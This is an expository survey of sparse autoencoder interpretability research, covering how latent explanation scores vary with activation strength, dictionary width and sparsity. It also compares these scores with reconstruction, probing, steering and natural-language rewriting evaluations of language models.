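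Dense latents also tend to come in opposite pairs. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so the two represent the positive and negative sides of a single line, much like a neuron's two poles. Each side therefore gets its own explanation, an advantage that neurons have only when researchers separate their poles.

Most neurons in models like Gemma and Llama are active to some degree on almost every token, so dense latents may be a fairer comparison for them than the average latent. If dense latents scored about as badly as neurons on the same test, much of the gap would come from how often a unit fires rather than from whether it is a neuron or a latent. The published comparisons combine dense and sparse latents in one median, so they can't show whether this is the case.

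## Strong and weak activations

Most explanations describe what a unit responds to when it is strongly active. Researchers tend to give the explainer the strongest examples because these usually show a pattern most clearly. EleutherAI's pipeline can also mark only the tokens above a chosen share of an excerpt's highest activation, which hides weaker activations within the excerpt. Practice still varies, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) contrasts EleutherAI's use of examples from ten activation levels with Neuron to Graph's random sample of up to 16 examples.

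Descriptions usually fit weak activations less well than strong ones. How much this matters depends on whether weak activations affect what the model does, and researchers disagree about that.

### Activation intervals in the one-layer model

Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples, so Bricken and colleagues rated 11 equal activation intervals separately. The interpretations fit the latents' stronger intervals better than their weaker ones.

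Intervals of equal width can contain very different numbers of activations. Suppose a latent's activations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a maximum of 11. The lowest interval then contains 63% of all activations, while the top five together contain about 0.25%. The median rating of 12 out of 14 counts every interval equally, so it may be a poor guide to a typical activation.

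The latent for Arabic script gives the clearest figures, because a program can check whether each token is in Arabic script. When the latent is barely active, 25% of tokens are, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the training text.

Some apparent errors come from the checking program. For the DNA latent, the program looked for strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. In the examples the team displayed, the latent was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the program. It also fired just after the "5" in "5'-TCT", before the DNA sequence started. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

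Other weak activations may be real errors. The team suggests that a latent's direction could be slightly off from the correct one. Suppose it is tilted 20 degrees from the direction for Arabic towards a perpendicular direction for Hebrew. An Arabic token of strength 10 would produce an activation of 9.4, and a Hebrew token of the same strength would produce 3.4. The strongest activations would all be on Arabic tokens, but the weaker ones would be on a mixture of Arabic and Hebrew.

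Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M. One latent fires mostly on apostrophes, and the share of apostrophes is higher among its stronger activations.

### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents on their 0-to-3 specificity scale. The latents respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with these interpretations, but specificity fell as activations got weaker. The team chose these latents because they were simple to interpret, so other latents may score lower.

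Many weaker activations were still related to the interpretation. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and the transit latent responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

The team offers several explanations for the drop in specificity. Activation strength might represent confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. In either case, the weaker activations would be part of the latent's meaning. Alternatively, the dictionary might not separate concepts cleanly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the description might be slightly wrong in a way that matters more at low activations. We can't tell from the ratings which of these explanations are correct.

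### Explanations from the strongest texts or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues tested whether to give the explainer weaker activations. They used three kinds of sample to write explanations for the same Gemma 2 9B dictionary, then tested the explanations on active texts from every tenth of the activation range. The table gives median scores.

| Texts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
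|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The embedding score treats an explanation as a search query. A small model turns the explanation and the test texts into vectors, and the score is the probability that an active text is closer to the explanation than an inactive one. Explanations written from the strongest texts may score best here because they are more specific, which makes them better queries. This result deserves less weight than the others because the embedding score correlated with human ratings at only 0.32, less than half the correlation for fuzzing.

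Explanations written from the most strongly activating texts involve a trade-off that the medians don't show. With them, the scorer was better at rejecting inactive texts but missed more of the active ones, especially those with the weakest activations. Explanations written from the whole range also worked less well on weak activations, but the drop was smaller.

Suppose a scorer using a narrow explanation accepts 54 of 100 active texts and rejects 90 of 100 inactive ones. The explanation's detection score is 0.72. With a broader explanation, the scorer might accept 68 and reject 80, which raises the score to 0.74 but doubles the number of inactive texts wrongly accepted. For a latent that rarely fires, someone searching ordinary text might well prefer the narrow explanation.

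A test weighted towards strong activations, like OpenAI's or Transluce's, would largely miss the narrow explanation's main weakness.

### The buffer and food latents

The choice of examples can matter much more for one latent than the medians suggest. It had opposite effects on Paulo and colleagues' buffer and food latents:

| Latent | Texts shown | Explanation, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
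| Buffer, layer 8 | Strongest | Things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer, layer 8 | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food, layer 32 | Strongest | Food, including leftovers and eating, serving or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food, layer 32 | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

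A scorer using an explanation of the buffer latent as "things that separate or protect" would probably reject a text about a film buff. The broader explanation covers such texts but may still miss a simpler pattern. "Buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" all start with the same four letters, so the latent may mostly be detecting that spelling.

The detection score suggests that most of the food latent's weaker activations fit the food explanation and are not noise, even though the explainer missed the pattern when its sample included them. To reach 0.89, the scorer must have accepted at least 78 of every 100 active texts, even if it never wrongly accepted an inactive one. Only about ten of those 100 texts would have come from the strongest tenth of the range, so the scorer must also have accepted most of the texts with weaker activations.

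Neither way of choosing examples is best for every latent. One could write an explanation from each sample and keep the one that scores higher on a separate set of texts. For these two latents, that would probably have selected the explanations with fuzzing scores of 0.95 and 0.89.

### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues aren't very concerned about low specificity at weak activations, because they expect the largest activations to have the most influence on the model. They also found that setting weak activations to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

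Bricken and colleagues expect strong activations to matter most because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledge that the argument is less secure for deeper models, where later layers can change the effect.

Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* provides some evidence from a deeper model. Small changes to GPT-2's activations had little effect on its output, as one would expect if the network corrects small errors caused by superposition. But smaller changes were enough to affect the output when they were towards a feature's direction than when they were in random directions. A weak latent activation may therefore have more effect than random noise of the same size.

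The reconstruction result is also weaker evidence than it seems. Reconstruction error squares the activations, so weak activations can have little effect on it and still be important for the output. Suppose 30 latents with perpendicular directions each have an activation of 1, and another has an activation of 10. Removing the 30 weak ones adds 30 to the squared error, while removing the strong one adds 100. But if all of them promote the same token in proportion to their activation, the weak ones together contribute three times as much as the strong one.

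The 2024 forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming latents based on their strongest activations gives a false sense of security. From Anthropic's chart, the post estimates that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is clearly about the bridge in fewer than 10% of its activations. In the median case, Claude had rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the latent is used. Someone steering a model can set a latent far above its usual maximum, where its meaning is clear. But shutting down a model whenever a "code error" latent fires would cause many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them but also miss some real errors.

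In a reply to the post, one commenter agrees that weak activations matter, but proposes giving each activation a weight equal to its strength. Bricken and colleagues had done this for their Arabic latent and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. In the exponential example above, the weights would be:

| Activations | Share of total activation |
|---|---|
| Strongest 10% | 33% |
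| Next 40% | 52% |
| Weakest 50% | 15% |

If real latents have a similar distribution, the weakest half of their activations may not matter much. But an explanation that fits only the strongest tenth would leave out two thirds of the total activation, so the dispute is partly about which activations count as weak.

The commenter also raises a problem for circuits. A later latent might combine one latent's weak activation with the activations of others, in which case understanding only the strong activations wouldn't be enough to explain when the later latent fires. In principle, several weakly active latents could together represent something important, such as deception, even if none of their descriptions mentions it.

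### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have removed latents' activations one level at a time and measured the effect on a language model's output, and the available evidence is indirect.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) tested dictionaries with fewer active latents per token than they had in training. TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained with 128 active latents adapted poorly when limited to the strongest 64 or 32. Many more of their latents became almost dead, firing less than once in 100,000 tokens. A dictionary trained to work at every limit up to 128 kept more of its latents alive.

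Weaker latents evidently contribute something in an ordinary dictionary. But this test ranks each latent against the others on the same token, not against its own usual level, so it could remove every activation of a latent whose maximum is low, including its clearest examples. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if researchers removed only each latent's weak activations.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight latents in an image classifier. Suppressing a latent only where it was strongest in the image had almost no effect. Suppressing it everywhere lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098, while suppressing random latents had an effect close to zero. Activity away from the peak therefore contributed more in total than the peak. The effect was still too small to change any of the classifier's answers. Some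 of the other activations may also have been nearly as strong as the peak.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests whether the strength of an activation matters, using the model's own units instead of latents. The team allowed each unit only two values, one for activations below a threshold and one for those above it, and measured how well the model still performed its tasks. Models with more non-zero weights generally performed better under this restriction. Sparser models had smaller circuits, so a simple circuit can still depend on how active its units are.

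Many users of dictionaries record only whether a latent is active, not how strongly. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework for finding patterns in collections of text, ignores activation strength by default because researchers don't understand it well. If any activation above zero counts as active, weak activations get as much weight as strong ones, even though explanations fit the weak ones less well.

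### How the choice of range affects neurons

A neuron's "whole range" usually covers far more text than a latent's, so the same percentile covers very different amounts of text for the two. If a neuron is active on every token, the strongest tenth of its activations covers 10% of tokens, which is more than 300 times as much text as all the activations of the average latent in the wider Gemma dictionary.

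Testing only the strongest activations can make neurons look more interpretable than they are. This may be why neurons roughly matched latents on the strongest activations in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test.

Testing the whole range of activations can instead bias the comparison against neurons. Goodfire found that removing most weak neuron activations hardly affected Qwen's predictions, so a test may lower neurons' scores for activity that the model barely uses. A dictionary's thresholds or limit on active latents have already removed much of its weak activity.

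A single cut-off for all units doesn't solve the problem either, because their activations have different scales. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) counted interpretable latents only among those with activations above 15. By this count, ReLU and Gated dictionaries each had just over 1,000, TopK had more than 3,000, and the paper's own design had more than 4,000. But the team suspected a lower cut-off would suit crosscoders better, so the crosscoders' result at 15 might not reflect their quality.

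A fairer comparison could choose each unit's cut-off so that neurons and latents cover the same share of text. It could instead weight each activation, weak or strong, by how much removing it changes the model's output, though this would take more compute.

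## Explanation scores beside other measures of dictionary quality

A dictionary can have well-explained latents and still describe the model poorly, because an explanation score depends only on when each latent is active. Researchers also measure how accurately a dictionary reproduces the model's activations, how well it separates concepts, and how useful its latents are. Settings that raise explanation scores often worsen some of these other measures.

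### What the other measures test

Reconstruction measures compare the model's activations x with the dictionary's version, x̂. The simplest is the share of the variance in x that x̂ fails to explain. Another, loss recovered, puts x̂ into the model in place of x and checks the next-token predictions:

loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(x̂)) / (L(zero) − L(x))

L(x) is the model's normal loss, L(x̂) is its loss with the reconstruction, and L(zero) is its loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that a poor dictionary can look good. If the three losses are 2, 3 and 13, the dictionary recovers 91% of the loss, even though a rise from 2 to 3 is very large.

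In a forum post, Lucius Bushnaq suggests a stricter measure, the compute needed to train a model as good as the altered one. With the best dictionary he knew of, OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, the altered model was as good as one trained with about 10% of the original model's compute.

The other main measures are:

- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, from one or a few latents.
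- **Absorption:** how often specific latents take over some of a broad latent's cases, as with pigs and mammals.
- **Disentanglement:** whether researchers can change one concept without affecting others. One test, RAVEL, copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender, and checks whether removing the gender latents makes it more accurate.
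- **Steering and editing:** whether changing a latent changes the model's output in the intended way.

### How the measures move with width, sparsity and design

Karvonen and colleagues applied eight such measures to the SAEBench dictionaries. The table summarises the trends for most designs.

| Measure | In wider dictionaries | At lower L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Better | Often better |
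| Loss recovered | Better | Worse |
| Absorption | Worse | Worse |
| RAVEL | Mostly worse | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Mostly worse | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |

Choosing a dictionary by its explanation score alone would therefore tend to favor wide, very sparse dictionaries, which also have the worst absorption. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

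Explanation scores probably miss absorption because of how the tests choose texts. Suppose 8% of all words begin with S, and a latent for these words does not activate on 5% of them. In a test on single words, the explanation "words that begin with S" would be wrong about only 0.4% of the inactive words, which would lower balanced accuracy by 0.002.

The ranking of designs also depends on the measure. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity, including absorption and RAVEL, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK. It was also the only design that generally got better at spurious correlation removal as it got wider. ReLU dictionaries did worse than every other design on reconstruction, absorption and disentanglement, but those with an L0 above 200 were the best at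 probing with a single latent.

Karvonen and colleagues note that explanation scores are often similar across dictionary designs, whereas Matryoshka dictionaries led by 30–40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The lead on spurious correlation removal didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions less clearly.

### Massive activations

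In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. These massive activations can make the first principal component account for almost all of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this distorts both reconstruction figures and the choice of which latents to study.

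If w is the share of variance along that direction, the total unexplained share is

U(total) = w · U(first component) + (1 − w) · U(everything else)

A dictionary that reproduces the first component almost perfectly can explain nearly all of the total variance even if it reproduces the rest badly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance (w ≈ 0.999), and dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the variance outside that component.

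A TopK dictionary can build the dominant direction from many different combinations of latents, so each training run produces a different combination. Removing one of these latents disrupts the combination and damages the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In the models where this effect was strongest, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

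As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table shows how this changed explanation scores. One language model wrote the explanations and a second tested them. The scores work like detection scores but use the second model's confidence, and chance is 0.5. The last column gives the change in probing accuracy with 20 latents, averaged over four tasks.

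| Model | 100 most important latents | 100 random latents | Probing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 to 0.727 | 0.753 to 0.757 | −0.31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 to 0.732 | 0.773 to 0.755 | +0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 to 0.722 | 0.789 to 0.818 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.835 to 0.742 | 0.819 to 0.805 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 to 0.760 | 0.832 to 0.806 | +0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 to 0.768 | 0.833 to 0.801 | +0.26 |

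The large changes are all among the most important latents, so the problem would barely show up in a random sample, which is what most studies score. The size of the gain also depends on which language models serve as explainer and scorer. Swapping the two reduced GPT-2's gain from 0.26 to 0.05.

Llama's score fell even though its reconstruction outside the first component improved. This may be because its massive activations occur almost only at the start of a text. Each test excerpt ends at the token in question, so a latent that fires only on the first token produces one-token excerpts, which are very easy to recognise. If so, the earlier, higher score came from latents that reveal little about the model.

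Probing results hardly changed, probably because the probes chose latents by how well they predicted the labels, not by their importance. Editing results changed much more. Delisle and Tan altered five of the 50 most important latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5%. Excluding latents aligned with the first component raised it to 31.9% even with the original dictionary, so most of the gain came from choosing different latents.

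### Probing on 113 datasets

If latents correspond to the model's own concepts, they should help a classifier learn a concept from few or unreliable examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They trained classifiers on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma 2 9B dictionaries and compared them with five standard methods that used the model's raw activations.

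For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including the latents as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

The latents also gave no average benefit in harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, or up to half the labels flipped at random. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better. The core results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

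Latents could be easy to explain and still do worse than a classifier on raw activations, because the classifier can use information that the dictionary discards. The results for scarce data count more heavily against latents, since a short list of meaningful concepts should help most when data is scarce. But these results don't favour neurons, which also usually did worse than trained classifiers in Shone and Dunlap's harmful-text test.

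Dictionaries with a higher L0 made better probes, although a lower L0 tends to raise explanation scores.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the explanations themselves. It used published explanations of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of four layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing the concept each explanation describes, and difficult negative examples that use a related word in a different sense.

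A detection score starts from texts that activate a latent and checks whether the explanation fits them. AxBench starts from texts that fit the explanation and checks whether the latent is active, so it can reveal cases that the latent misses. To score steering, a language model gave each of the steered model's answers three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

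| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent whose explanation names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This simple calculation beat the latents on both tasks.

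Comparing the first two rows separates the quality of the dictionary from that of its explanations. Choosing a latent using labelled examples instead of its explanation raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries evidently contained good detectors for many of these concepts, but choosing by explanation selected other latents. Wu and colleagues partly blame the explanations, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

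The weakness was clearer for rare concepts. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for latents and from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Better detection didn't improve steering in AxBench. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. Knowing when a latent is active may not help predict what happens when someone changes it.

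*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a score can fail to predict the effects of steering. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies with the activations those prompts produce. Steering can push the activations in a direction in which they never varied, and two models that behave identically on every observed prompt can respond differently to that push. A score that depends only on the observed activations and outputs is the same for both models. Guo and colleagues studied statistical measures such as correlations and probe coefficients, but the argument also covers explanation scores.

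They propose estimating the effect from the model's gradient:

predicted effect = average of (change in activation) · (gradient of the output)

This method correctly predicted whether removing a single latent would make the output rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, across four pairs of models and dictionaries. Predictions from probes were right in only 17–35% of cases. They probably did worse than guessing partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect for a latent that fires earlier.

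In an example that Guo and colleagues chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first by a statistical measure barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

The experiments suggest that some poor steering results come from choosing the wrong latents. They compare ways of choosing latents, so they don't show that better choices would make steering competitive with prompting.

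### Running a model on its explanations

If the explanations of a dictionary's latents were complete, a language model could read them, predict every activation, and stand in for the encoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, using a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active per token:

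1. Llama 3 8B read each latent's one-sentence explanation and a text, then predicted the latent's activation on the last token from 0 to 10.
2. The team rescaled each latent's predictions so that their distribution matched that of its real activations.
3. They kept the 32 highest predictions and passed them through the transcoder's decoder into the rest of Pythia.

The result combines the quality of the explanations with that of the dictionary. If y is the block's real output, ŷ the transcoder's output with real latents z, and ỹ its output with predicted latents z̃, then

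y − ỹ = (y − ŷ) + D(z − z̃)

The first term measures what the dictionary misses, and the second what the explanations get wrong. A dictionary can't do well if its latents are easy to describe but leave out much of what the block computes, or if they reproduce the block but nobody can describe them. The test also weights each mistake by its effect on Pythia's predictions. For neurons the first term would be zero, so the same test could compare neurons and latents on one scale.

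Using the transcoder with its real latents raised Pythia's loss to that of a version trained on a quarter of the data. When every latent was instead predicted from its explanation, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data, about the same as setting the block's output to zero. Replacing a random subset of latents with predictions raised the loss more than zeroing the block did. A residual-stream SAE gave similar results.

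The main cause was false alarms. When a latent was inactive, predictions based on its explanation were correct about 80% of the time on average. That would be respectable in a detection test, but about 32,700 latents are inactive on any one token, so a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms alongside 32 real activations. Even a 1% error rate would produce about 330. Rescaling removed most of the false alarms but also many correct predictions.

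This also helps explain why Goodfire's descriptions of Qwen neurons did much better in a similar test. Goodfire replaced one neuron at a time, so false alarms from thousands of units couldn't add up.

The failure is strong evidence that one-sentence explanations are far from a full account of what a layer does. It is weaker evidence about the latents themselves, because the predictor was a small model that judged each latent separately, and part of the problem was calibration. When the team rescaled the predictions using the true distribution of activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than one with the block zeroed. Latents with higher detection scores also had more accurate predictions, so the ordinary scores do provide relevant information.

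Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe the earlier results as mostly negative and question whether a latent needs a short verbal description to be interpretable. They showed people four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 105 latents from a small language model, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For texts with the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. Some latents may therefore have a recognisable pattern that a single sentence doesn't describe precisely enough to simulate their activations.

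### Explainability and reconstruction together

A reply to Bushnaq's post proposes judging dictionaries by their reconstruction and by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient conditions for each latent to be active. A new dictionary would count as progress if it improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

Judging dictionaries by both reconstruction and explanation scores would prevent either measure from being decisive alone. Neurons reconstruct a layer perfectly but have had lower explanation scores, while a dictionary of a few very clear latents would have high explanation scores but reconstruct the layer poorly. Anthropic took this combined approach when it compared transcoders with thresholded neurons.

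Karvonen and colleagues object to a combined score because any weighting of the measures would be arbitrary. Using two axes also avoids part of this problem. But in their results, widening a dictionary usually improves both explanation scores and reconstruction while making absorption worse, so a comparison on those two axes would tend to favor the widest dictionary and miss its worse absorption.

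Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries for random networks often matched those for trained ones on both reconstruction and explanation scores, so good results on both measures wouldn't show that a dictionary had found something the model learned. Comparing dictionaries on these measures would require a random network as a baseline and a reconstruction measure that a single dominant direction can't inflate.

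*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, a newer method that trains descriptions directly for reconstruction, without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on three Claude models. One language model turns an activation into text, and another rebuilds the activation from that text. The descriptions are readable and informative, but they also make false claims about what the model has read, so a description can help rebuild an activation and still be partly wrong. Further training doesn't make the false claims less frequent.
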